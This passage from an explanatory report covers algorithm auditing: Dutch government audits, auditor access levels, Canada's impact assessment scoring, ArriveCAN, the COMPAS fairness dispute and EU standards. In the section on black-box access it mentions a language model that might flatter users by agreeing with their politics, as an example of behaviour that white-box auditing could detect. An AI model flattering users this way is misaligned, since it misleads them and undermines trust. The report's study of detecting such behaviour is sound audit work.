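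| Had inadequate IT controls | Awarded housing benefit; assessed state pensions; decided on pandemic support for businesses |
| Failed on several counts | Forecast where crime would occur; judged the quality of passport photographs; checked whether foreign nationals had already registered |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The passport office had outsourced its software and couldn't verify for itself that the software judged photographs correctly. The police did not check their crime forecasts for bias.

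The Court's auditors work much as they would when auditing accounts. They use documents and interviews to rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then judge how much risk remains, according to van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. An ineffective control means high risk unless something else compensates for it.

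A financial auditor who doubted a control would test more invoices. The Court found that the police had no check for bias, which leaves open whether their forecasts were biased. An organisation can also pass an audit because it has good procedures, even if those procedures measure the wrong thing. If the hospital software's maker had regularly checked its cost predictions for racial differences, the control would have worked, but the product would still have been biased.

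The state secretary for digitisation promised action in 2022, but the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. The police have since dropped the crime-forecasting system. In *Vragen van het lid El Abassi* (2026), written answers to a member of parliament, the justice minister said the system no longer met current standards and would take more effort to fix than it was worth. He did not mention the Court's audit, so it is unclear whether the audit influenced the decision.

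The Court has continued to examine algorithms in its annual audits. In 2024 it counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. About half had no proper risk assessment, and only 5% appeared in the public register, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

In 2026 the Court returned to the police to examine iTrechter, a program that searches data from sources such as number-plate cameras for patterns that suggest crime. The Court's report on the justice ministry, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, covers 48 risks and concludes that the police had most of them fully or partly under control. For example, a prosecutor has to approve each search profile. But the police had not carried out the data protection assessment the law requires. The team the Court studied also didn't track what its alerts led to, so nobody could work out how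 many were right.

Members of parliament then asked the Court for details. It replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that the police had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination and, for about half of the profiles examined, had not explicitly justified the personal data they used.

### Is black-box access enough?

The Court could demand documents because it is a public auditor. Most auditors have to negotiate, and specialists disagree about how much access they should insist on. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe three kinds that go beyond the inputs and outputs of a black-box test:

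- With **grey-box access**, the auditor also sees some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an answer.
- With **white-box access**, the auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights, and train it further.
- With **outside-the-box access**, the auditor sees the code, training data, documentation and results of internal tests.

They object to relying on black-box access mainly because no one can try every input, so a system can pass any number of tests and still have a fault. An auditor with access to the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input would worsen the output most, and so find rare failures that guesswork would miss.

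They also worry that a company that knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. When a test finds a fault, the auditor often can't tell which part of the system caused it.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for flattery. An auditor with white-box access can check whether the values the model computes internally differ between users who say they are conservative and those who say they are liberal. If no statistical method can use those values to distinguish the two groups, the model is very unlikely to be adjusting its answers to their politics.

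The argument is strongest for large neural networks, which supply most of the paper's evidence. The call-centre program adds up a few weighted answers, so an auditor could probably work out the weights by submitting enough well-chosen applications.

The main difficulty with inside access is that the company has to grant it and will usually attach conditions. To protect trade secrets, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses through a remote connection that doesn't let them copy the model, or work in a secure room on the company's premises. Confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest could follow those in financial auditing.

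These safeguards reduce the risk of leaks, but they also make the auditor more dependent on the company. The company runs the remote connection and may dispute the auditor's requests. The auditor has to trust that the model being tested is the one customers use, and a strict confidentiality clause could prevent the auditor from publishing an embarrassing result. A tester who applies through the ordinary form avoids these problems.

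Some outsiders have seen inside a system without accepting such terms. Obermeyer and colleagues got their data through a hospital that used the software. They had no contact with its maker until they had finished, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the training data, model file and code of a system that Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients, but this took two years. Researchers can't count on finding a cooperative customer or a public body that will release its files.

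### Matching the access to the question

Cen and Alur agree that black-box access isn't always sufficient, but consider it the minimum for any meaningful audit because the same training data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. Reading about the data or procedure can raise suspicions, but only the trained model provides direct evidence of how the system behaves.

The access an auditor needs depends on the question. To compare the call centre's selection rates, the auditor needs only the program's outputs and a realistic set of applicants. The auditor can't tell from outputs whether the vendor took reasonable care, and needs design records for that. Cen and Alur give an example from Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts. The company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately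 likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weights early on could have asked the company to justify them.

Cen and Alur make the question precise by writing an audit as a statistical test. If the call centre must keep the gap between men's and women's selection rates within five percentage points, the requirement is:

g = |men's rate − women's rate| − 0.05, and the program complies if g ≤ 0

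The auditor also has to decide what to presume before seeing any evidence. Suppose the company hands over records of 100 men and 100 women, and the program recommended 50% of the men and 48% of the women. With so few records, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 14 points. If the auditor presumes that the program complies, the company passes, because these records don't prove a violation. That presumption would give the company a reason to hand over as few records as possible.

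If the auditor presumes that the program does not comply, the company can't pass with the same records. If the two rates stayed the same, it would need to supply about 1,500 records for each sex to show with 95% confidence that the gap is below five points. This presumption gives the company a reason to share its records, which may be more effective than arguing over each document.

### Records that an auditor can cross-check

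An auditor with full access still has to decide whether to believe the records. Financial auditors have an advantage because companies keep their books by double entry, recording each transaction in at least two accounts. When the laboratory company sells $1,000 of test kits on credit, it adds $1,000 to its sales and $1,000 to the amount customers owe. When the customer pays, the amount owed falls by $1,000 and the bank balance rises by the same amount. A manager who invents a sale must also invent a debt, and later explain why nobody has paid it or fake a payment. The auditor can ask the customer to confirm the debt and the bank to confirm the balance.

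The documentation of an algorithm has no such structure. If the call-centre vendor writes that it trained the program on 4,000 files after discarding 300 incomplete ones, no other account has to balance with that statement, and no bank holds a copy of the figures. Employees of the company that built the program usually write the documentation. An auditor can count the files, or retrain the program and check whether the weights match, but only if the vendor kept the data. The hospital's medical records served much like a bank's letter, since they came from outside the company that made the software.

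Auditors of algorithms often have little documentation to check. US law has required listed companies to keep accurate books since 1977, but van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen describe government bodies with a backlog of under-documented algorithms. At one, a small team was trying to finish more than fifty data protection assessments.

Even good documentation of an automated system goes out of date. A model card describes one version of a program, and the vendor may retrain the program without updating the card. A company's accounts for 2025, by contrast, still describe 2025 however much the business changes afterwards.

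## Impact assessment before a system is used

An impact assessment forecasts a system's effects, normally while the organisation can still change the design or drop the project, whereas an auditor who reviews documents examines choices already made. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* treats impact assessment as work that continues throughout the system's use. Before buying the program, the call centre company would write down which applicants the program might wrongly reject, how much that would hurt them and what the company would do about it.

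### From environmental assessment to software

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which the US Congress passed in 1969, a federal agency that wants to build a dam has to describe the likely effects and the alternatives. It doesn't have to choose the least harmful alternative. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the act forbids uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones. But opponents can sue over a careless assessment, and a court can delay the dam until the agency corrects it.

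Privacy law adopted impact assessment. Since 2002, US agencies have had to assess the privacy impact of new computer systems that collect personal information. The GDPR has required companies and public bodies in the European Union to make similar assessments since 2018 when their use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk.

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies. Before acquiring a system, an agency would tell the public about it, publish its own assessment of the likely harms and invite comments. It would also give outside researchers access to study the system over time. People could challenge an inadequate assessment or an unfair use. Canada's government adopted self-assessment and publication the following year, but gave outside researchers no comparable right of access.

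### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is normally responsible for the impact assessment. The project team answers its questions, ideally with specialists in data, law and service delivery, once at the start of the design and again shortly before launch. The department publishes the second version.

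According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Mitigation means measures that reduce the risk, such as keeping a log of changes or giving people a way to appeal. The risk points add up to the raw impact score. If the team earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level:

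| Level | Score | Expert review before launch | Who makes the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | Not required | Software may decide alone | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Required | Software may decide alone | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | Required | A person | The head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | Required | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

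Some duties apply at every level, including testing the system, monitoring its results and giving people a way to challenge decisions.

The department chooses its own reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and they can come from elsewhere in government. For example, data scientists at the foreign ministry reviewed a model the immigration department built to speed up work permits.

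### Scoring an invented tool

Suppose a department that pays a disability benefit has a backlog of claims. It wants a program, trained on old claims, to recommend some new claims for quick payment and send the rest to an officer who asks for more evidence. The questions answered below appear in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The maximum scores are official, but the points in this example are invented.

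| Area | Some of the team's answers | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | The benefit serves groups that face discrimination | 12 | 22 |
| System | An outside company built the program | 6 | 17 |
| Algorithm | It learns from data and is hard to explain | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | It concerns social assistance | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | It supports an officer; a mistake could seriously affect someone's income but is reversible | 27 | 52 |
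| Data | It uses personal information from several sources | 36 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **90** | **169** |

The raw score is 53% of the maximum, which puts the tool at Level III. To get the deduction, the team needs at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means 62. With 61 points, the tool stays at Level III. With 62, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II, where the head of the department doesn't have to approve it and a person doesn't have to make the final decision. Many of the mitigation questions at the design stage begin "Will you", so the team can earn the 62nd point with a promise.

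The weights also matter, because a simple program that uses little data can do serious harm and still score low. A third of the risk points concern data, slightly more than the share for effects on people. A tool with the maximum score for both "decision" and "impact" and zero elsewhere would have 60 points, or 36%, and would reach only Level II, though no real system would score that way.

Teams that don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This rule is strict for mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but lenient for risk questions, because not knowing the answer keeps the risk score down.

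### What departments write

A published assessment shows how much discretion the team has. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe software used for unemployment benefits. When new information arrives about an old claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these tasks arise each year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The software predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so the department can close the cases with no predicted change without an officer working on them.

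The team scored the program at 30 points on an earlier version of the questionnaire, which made it Level I. The team answered that the clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the program would have "little to no impact" on their economic interests. In the next answer, it said the worst case would be the program marking a claim as unchanged when the person is owed a higher benefit. It answered six questions, including those on people's rights and on their dignity and privacy, with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog.

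The team also reported that the model "accurately identifies claims with no change in benefits" 90% of the time. If this means that 90% of the claims marked "no change" need none, the department would be wrong about 10,000 of every 100,000 claims it closes this way. If it means that the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, the figure doesn't show how many other claims the department closes by mistake. As safeguards, officers check a random selection of the closed claims, and anyone who asks about their file gets a recalculation. There is no evidence that the model has harmed anyone, but its Level I rating meant that no expert had to review these answers before launch.

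The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a similar tool show a lower score (27) but a higher impact level (II). The two teams probably used different versions of the questionnaire. The government has repeatedly revised the questions and scoring since 2019 (Kaye, *AI Governance on the Ground*, 2024), so readers can't compare scores without checking the version.

Compliance was slow at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. In 2024 the Canadian researcher Joanna Redden published a list of about 300 automated tools in government use, at a time when the public could find fewer than 20 assessments. The gap shows how little of the government's automation the assessments covered, but it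 doesn't measure how many departments broke the rules, because many of the tools were older than the directive or outside its scope. The Treasury Board's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* reports that people consulted on the directive asked for stronger oversight and for assessments that were better and easier to find.

Involving the public takes money and time. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) describe a community-based assessment of a computer-vision pilot in San José, California. A front-page newspaper story revealed the pilot while the assessment was under way. They also ask who should pay for such work and how an organisation will respond to the evidence.

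### Europe and California

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment before the first use of certain high-risk systems. The organisation using the system must carry it out, not the developer. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, how it could harm them, who will supervise it and what will be done if things go wrong. The call-centre company would be exempt because it is an ordinary private employer, even though the act classes hiring software as high-risk.

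The act originally set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for this duty. The EU has since postponed it to December 2, 2027.

California's rules come from the state's privacy agency and apply to for-profit businesses that meet certain criteria, such as annual revenue above about $27 million. Among other things, they cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. A business using such software has to weigh its benefits against the risks to people's privacy. The call-centre company would probably be covered if it were large enough, since its recruiters seldom look at applicants below the threshold. An earlier draft also covered software that played a large part in a human decision, but the agency narrowed it in 2025 after objections from businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom.

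| | Canada | European Union, Article 27 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must assess** | Federal departments | Public bodies and some private companies | Larger for-profit businesses |
| **When** | For systems developed or bought since April 2020 | From December 2, 2027 | Since January 1, 2026, for new uses; by the end of 2027 for existing ones |
| **What the public sees** | The answers and the score | A summary from most public bodies; nothing from private companies | Nothing |
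| **Who checks** | Reviewers the department chooses, from Level II up | A regulator receives the results but need not approve them | The privacy agency or attorney general can demand the full report |

California businesses also have to send the agency basic information about their assessments, such as how many they have done. The first submissions are due by April 1, 2028, and an executive has to sign each one under penalty of perjury.

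The European regulator's role is the weakest part of Article 27. A bank could file a superficial assessment and start using its system the same day. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a paper from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, argues that authorities should be able to intervene before a system does harm, that people need ways to challenge the results, and that public participation should receive extra funding.

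### Why companies will shape the exercise

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued in 2021 that companies would bend impact assessment rules to suit themselves. In his account, these rules aim to make developers think about social effects while they can still change the design, and to create a record of their choices from which regulators and the public can learn.

He expected little early progress on the first aim. Only the developers know enough about a system to assess it, so a regulator has to leave much to their discretion and hope for good faith. Their employers have reasons to use that discretion to protect themselves. If an engineer writes that a hiring program may reject older applicants unfairly, those applicants' lawyers may later use the sentence as evidence in court. A cautious company will therefore want its staff to write less or more vaguely. Delaying a launch to investigate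 a risk also costs money.

Selbst drew on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research into American civil rights law. Employers had responded to that law by adopting anti-discrimination policies and setting up complaints offices. Judges gradually began to treat these measures as signs that an employer was obeying the law, even if they did little for employees. Employers had in effect helped to define compliance. Similarly, a completed impact assessment form could be taken as proof of care.

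Selbst still thought assessments worth requiring, because the second aim doesn't depend on full compliance. Even from a self-serving document, a regulator can learn which tests a company runs and which problems it finds hard, and use that to write better rules. He also hoped attitudes would change from within. Engineers had begun to develop their own documentation, such as model cards, and a law that built on these would meet less resistance than one that went against their habits.

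Although a government department wrote the assessment of the Canadian benefits program, it supports both parts of his argument. The assessment contains the same paragraph six times, which is poor evidence that anyone thought hard about people's rights. But because the department published it, any reader can find the 90% figure and ask what it means. The public won't be able to do this in California, where only officials can demand the reports.

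Motives may not be the only difficulty. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues carried out 107 assessments with people who build recommendation and subscription systems at a large online platform. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, they complain that the industry has no standard method. An assessor also needs something to measure, and the measure may miss the harm. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a company that limits the difference in face recognition accuracy between groups to 10%. This figure doesn't measure how a person is affected when the software repeatedly fails to recognise them.

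### ArriveCAN

ArriveCAN was an app that travellers to Canada used to submit their details during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it determined who was exempt from a 14-day quarantine. This task could have looked low-risk because the app applied a rule the government had already made, border officers reviewed doubtful cases, and the government could quickly withdraw a mistaken instruction. Someone completing the impact assessment questionnaire could honestly have described the effects as reversible and brief.

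On June 28, 2022, the border agency released version 3.0 of its app. If people with Apple devices saved a form after selecting the travellers and finished it later, the app did not calculate whether they were exempt and left the answer at its default, "false". About 10,200 fully vaccinated people received messages telling them to quarantine and report on their health or risk fines of up to $5,000. The agency fixed the fault after three weeks, and the government told the people affected six days after that.

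Border officers didn't notice the error because their own software correctly worked out the exemption on its own. The agency had run more than 1,800 test cases on the new version, plus 2,700 to check that older functions still worked. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) nevertheless concludes that the agency had not taken all reasonable steps. Since April 2022 the agency had offered an online form for vaccinated people who received quarantine messages by mistake, so it already knew such mistakes could happen.

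The Open Government Portal lists an October 2021 impact assessment of the part of the app that recognised proof of vaccination. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a witness told members of parliament that it was the only assessment they knew of and that it came a year and a half after the app was introduced. An earlier assessment would probably have missed the fault too, because questions about a system's purpose, data and safeguards can't reveal a programming mistake that hasn't happened yet.

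A good assessment could still have reduced the damage. If the team had asked which wrong message would hurt people most, it might have tested that message more thoroughly or chosen a different default value. The Privacy Commissioner's office recommends the more thorough testing. It also thinks that where people are supposed to make the final decision, the system should not act against anyone until a person has confirmed the action.

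An auditor who examined version 3.0 in use could have found the fault without predicting it. The officers' software recorded the affected travellers as exempt while the app recorded them as not exempt, so comparing the two sets of records would have revealed thousands of contradictions. An audit in May, however, would have examined a version without the defect.

Financial auditors arrive after the events, so they can check managers' statements against invoices and bank letters. An impact assessment forecasts a system's effects on people outside the organisation, and the organisation responsible for the system usually writes it. If the disability department predicts that few claimants will wait longer for their money, a reviewer can judge whether its assumptions are sensible but has no payment records to check yet. A year later, an auditor can use those records to count how many people the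 tool wrongly delayed.

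## Criteria: what a system is measured against

An auditor who counts the disability claims that a tool wrongly delayed has to decide what "wrongly" means and how many mistakes are too many. Auditors call the standards for such judgements criteria. In a financial audit, the criteria are the accounting standards, but somebody usually has to choose the criteria for an automated decision system, and that choice can determine whether the system passes.

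### What makes criteria suitable

Accountants also give opinions on things other than accounts, such as greenhouse gas emissions or compliance with a contract. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international rules for this work. Under IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, the criteria must have five characteristics:

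| Characteristic | What it means | A question to ask about the call-centre program |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The results help the intended readers make decisions | Would the finding help the company decide whether to keep using the program? |
| Complete | The criteria leave out nothing likely to change those decisions | Do they cover race and age as well as sex? |
| Reliable | Different auditors would get reasonably consistent results | Would two auditors with the same records report the same figure? |
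| Neutral | The results are free from bias | Did the vendor pick a measure because its program does well on it? |
| Understandable | The intended readers can understand the results | Would a recruiter know what a "pass" means? |

The IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, and "the program is fair" is too vague to qualify. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests a test for using a law as a criterion. If two materially different versions of the same information could both comply, the law is probably too vague to use without further detail. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so an auditor can't avoid the problem by promising less assurance.

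"Unbiased" fails this check at the call centre. The results of the company's trial support opposite conclusions:

| What "unbiased" might mean | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program recommends the same share of each group | 50% | 30% | No |
| It passes over the same share of good workers | 20% | 40% | No |
| It recommends the same share of bad workers | 20% | 10% | No |
| The people it recommends are equally likely to do well | 80% | 80% | Yes |

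Researchers call these measures demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality and predictive parity. The vendor could truthfully advertise that recommended applicants from both groups are equally likely to be good workers, while a rejected applicant from group B could correctly object that the program passes over good workers from her group twice as often as those from group A.

A more precise criterion would help. Suppose the auditor checks whether the false negative rates of the two groups differ by no more than five percentage points, and counts a satisfactory rating after one year as success. Two auditors with the same records should then get the same answer, and most readers could understand it. But precision doesn't make a criterion complete or neutral. The hospital software did well on a precise measure, how accurately it predicted patients' costs, and was still biased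 against Black patients.

Under the IAASB's rules, an auditor who has suitable criteria for only one aspect of a subject can report on that aspect alone, but may have to tell readers that the report doesn't cover the rest. An auditor could therefore give an opinion on the gap in false negative rates without giving one on whether the program is fair.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known disagreement about criteria concerns COMPAS, the risk score that Northpointe sold to US courts. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how journalists obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. The county used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial.

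COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, and compared it with whether the police arrested the person for a new offence within two years. This part of the analysis covered 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
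|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| All defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| **False positive rate** | 805 of 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| **Share of higher-risk defendants arrested again** | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |

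Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were, it had rated white defendants as low risk far more often than Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe answered with the measure in the last row. A higher-risk rating was right about as often for Black defendants as for white ones, and if anything slightly more often. The researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp similarly argued that defendants with the same score, such as a 7, were about equally likely to be arrested again whatever their race. Statisticians call this calibration. Judges have good reason to want it, because if a 7 meant a 40% risk for one group and a 60% risk for another, they would have to consider race to interpret the score.

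ProPublica's journalists meant to include only people they could follow for two years, but they applied the cutoff incorrectly to those who had been arrested again and so kept too many of them. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this error raised the measured overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so correcting it doesn't settle the argument.

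### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' measures are tied together by a formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the share of a group that is arrested again.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated higher risk who are arrested again. This was Northpointe's measure.
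- **FNR** is the false negative rate, the share of people arrested again whom the score had rated low risk.
- **FPR** is the false positive rate, the share of people not arrested again whom the score had rated higher risk.

The formula follows from counting the same people in different ways, so it holds for any score that sorts people into two categories. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must also differ.

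Take two groups of 1,000 defendants. In both groups PPV is 60%, so a higher-risk rating is equally trustworthy, and FNR is 40%, so the score misses the same share of people who go on to be arrested. The groups differ only in their base rates:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People arrested again | 500 | 400 |
| Of these, rated higher risk (60%) | 300 | 240 |
| Everyone rated higher risk | 500 | 400 |
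| Rated higher risk but not arrested again | 200 | 160 |
| Everyone not arrested again | 500 | 600 |
| **False positive rate** | 200 of 500 = 40% | 160 of 600 = 27% |

Both groups are treated the same in this example. The group with more arrests has more people rated higher risk, and so more mistaken ratings. It also has fewer people without a new arrest, so a larger share of them are mistakenly rated higher risk. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

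A designer can equalise the false positive rates only by making something else unequal. One way is to rate fewer people in the first group as higher risk. If PPV stays at 60%, lowering that group's false positive rate to 27% raises its false negative rate from 40% to 60%. Using the real COMPAS data, Chouldechova calculated that the same change would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%.

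Another way is to equalise both error rates and let PPV differ. In the example, 69% of the people rated higher risk in the first group would then be arrested again, compared with 60% in the second. Chouldechova thought this might be the better choice in some cases, and noted that a court could do it by setting a different cutoff for each group. A US employer could not do this openly, because since 1991 federal law has forbidden different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests.

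Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions: calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups for people who are arrested again, and the same average score in both groups for those who are not. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risks without software faces the same limits.

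### What an auditor can and can't conclude

A score usually cannot be unbiased in every sense, so the auditor has to name the measure of bias, and should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise a company that fails on one measure can look for another on which it passes.

The mathematics shows that some gap in error rates was unavoidable if a higher-risk rating was to be equally trustworthy for both groups, but it doesn't show that the gap had to be as large as it was for COMPAS. Suppose the score had kept its actual PPV for each group but had missed 40% of the people in each group who were arrested again. The false positive rates would then have been about 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants, a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 21. An auditor could investigate whether anyone could have built such a score from the available data.

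Differences in criminal records don't fully explain the gap either. Among people who were not arrested again, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

The most important measure depends on what people do with the score. Suppose a court sentenced everyone rated higher risk to 12 months in jail and released everyone else. With ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not have been arrested again would spend an average of 5.4 months in jail, compared with 2.8 months for similar white defendants. Someone worried about needless imprisonment would therefore look at false positive rates. If the court instead used the score to offer drug treatment or help with finding work, a higher-risk rating could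 be a benefit, and false negatives would be the more serious mistake.

Every figure in the dispute also depends on arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they catch Black offenders more often than white ones, some white defendants in the "not arrested again" rows did reoffend, and the true base rates are closer together than the recorded ones. A different fairness measure can't correct for this, because every measure compares the score with the same arrests.

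The choice between measures is partly ethical. Someone has to decide how much worse it is to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one, and who should bear the extra mistakes. A statistician can describe the consequences of each choice but has no special authority to make it. Cen and Alur leave this question out of their account of auditing and assume that what an audit should test for is already settled.

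### Turning a legal duty into checkable statements

When a law sets out a duty, an auditor at least has a starting point. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider breaks a law or standard into statements that can each be checked against evidence. The system complies only if all of them are true. The company normally runs the tests itself and submits its records. The auditor reviews the records and checks that they are genuine, for instance by watching an employee redo a calculation, then publishes a result for each statement.

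Lam and colleagues used New York City's law on hiring software, which measures bias by comparing groups' selection rates, as their example. They wrote 14 criteria, most with more detailed requirements underneath. Eight concern the calculation of bias, three concern who in the company is responsible for bias, and three concern the company's assessment of the risks. The law explicitly required only the calculation. They added the other criteria because they thought a company that didn't meet them was unlikely to do the calculation well.

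The duty to compare selection rates sounds simple, but someone first has to decide what counts as being selected. One criterion therefore requires the company to define the positive and negative outcomes clearly. For the call-centre program, the auditor would check four things under it:

1. **The outcome.** The company counts a score of 70 or above as selection. It has to explain why it uses this and not, for example, an invitation to an interview.
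2. **The threshold.** It has to explain why it chose 70.
3. **The settings.** It has to list every setting that a user can change, identify those that affect who is selected, and justify their default values. The vendor delivers the program with a threshold of 60.
4. **The settings used in the test.** It has to disclose which threshold the analysis used.

The last two can reveal a serious problem. Suppose the vendor did the analysis at its default threshold of 60, where the program recommends 65% of group A and 54% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.83. At the company's threshold of 70, the ratio is 0.6. Both calculations are correct, but only the second describes how the company treats applicants.

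If an impact ratio is below 0.8, a threshold taken from US employment guidelines, a separate criterion requires the company to justify the group's disadvantage, but not to raise the ratio. A company with a ratio of 0.6 could therefore meet the criterion with a good enough explanation. Another criterion specifies which statistical test to use. By that test, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the trial only about one time in 1,000.

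Some criteria would pass ICAEW's check better than others. Two auditors will get the same answer from a named statistical test, but they may well disagree about whether a company has justified its threshold. Splitting up the duty lets readers see that the auditors disagreed about the threshold and not the arithmetic, though the threshold remains a matter of judgement.

All the co-authors work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits. They acknowledge that they wrote the criteria with certain kinds of hiring software in mind, and that clients could study the criteria to work out how to pass. A criterion audit also can't be better than the law behind it. If the law names a poor measure, an auditor can carefully check that the company calculated it correctly, but the measure will still be poor.

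### The European standards

The European Union's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as checking training data for bias. At the European Commission's request, two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards that explain how to meet these requirements. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

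The first of these appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286, on quality management. It covers how a company organises its work, so it doesn't settle how to measure bias. Another standard, prEN 18283, is meant to do that. It opened for public comment in October and was still a draft in early December.

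Napolitano (2026) explains in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* that the draft leaves the choice of measure to the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the draft, a system can't do best on every measure at once. The provider has to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure for each risk, and decide, before testing begins, how large an error it will tolerate. It records all this in a "bias profile". The system is presumed unacceptable until the provider shows otherwise. Providers must test the data and the system's outputs, but the draft only recommends testing its real-world effects on people.

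Fixing the tolerance in advance makes it harder for a provider to adjust it to fit the results, although the provider could still run informal tests before writing anything down. The larger weakness is that the bias profile goes to the authorities, not the public, so a rejected applicant can't find out which measure the provider chose or why. Most high-risk systems used in employment, credit, education and welfare also need no outside audit before they go on sale, so the same company can choose the measure, run the test and judge the result.

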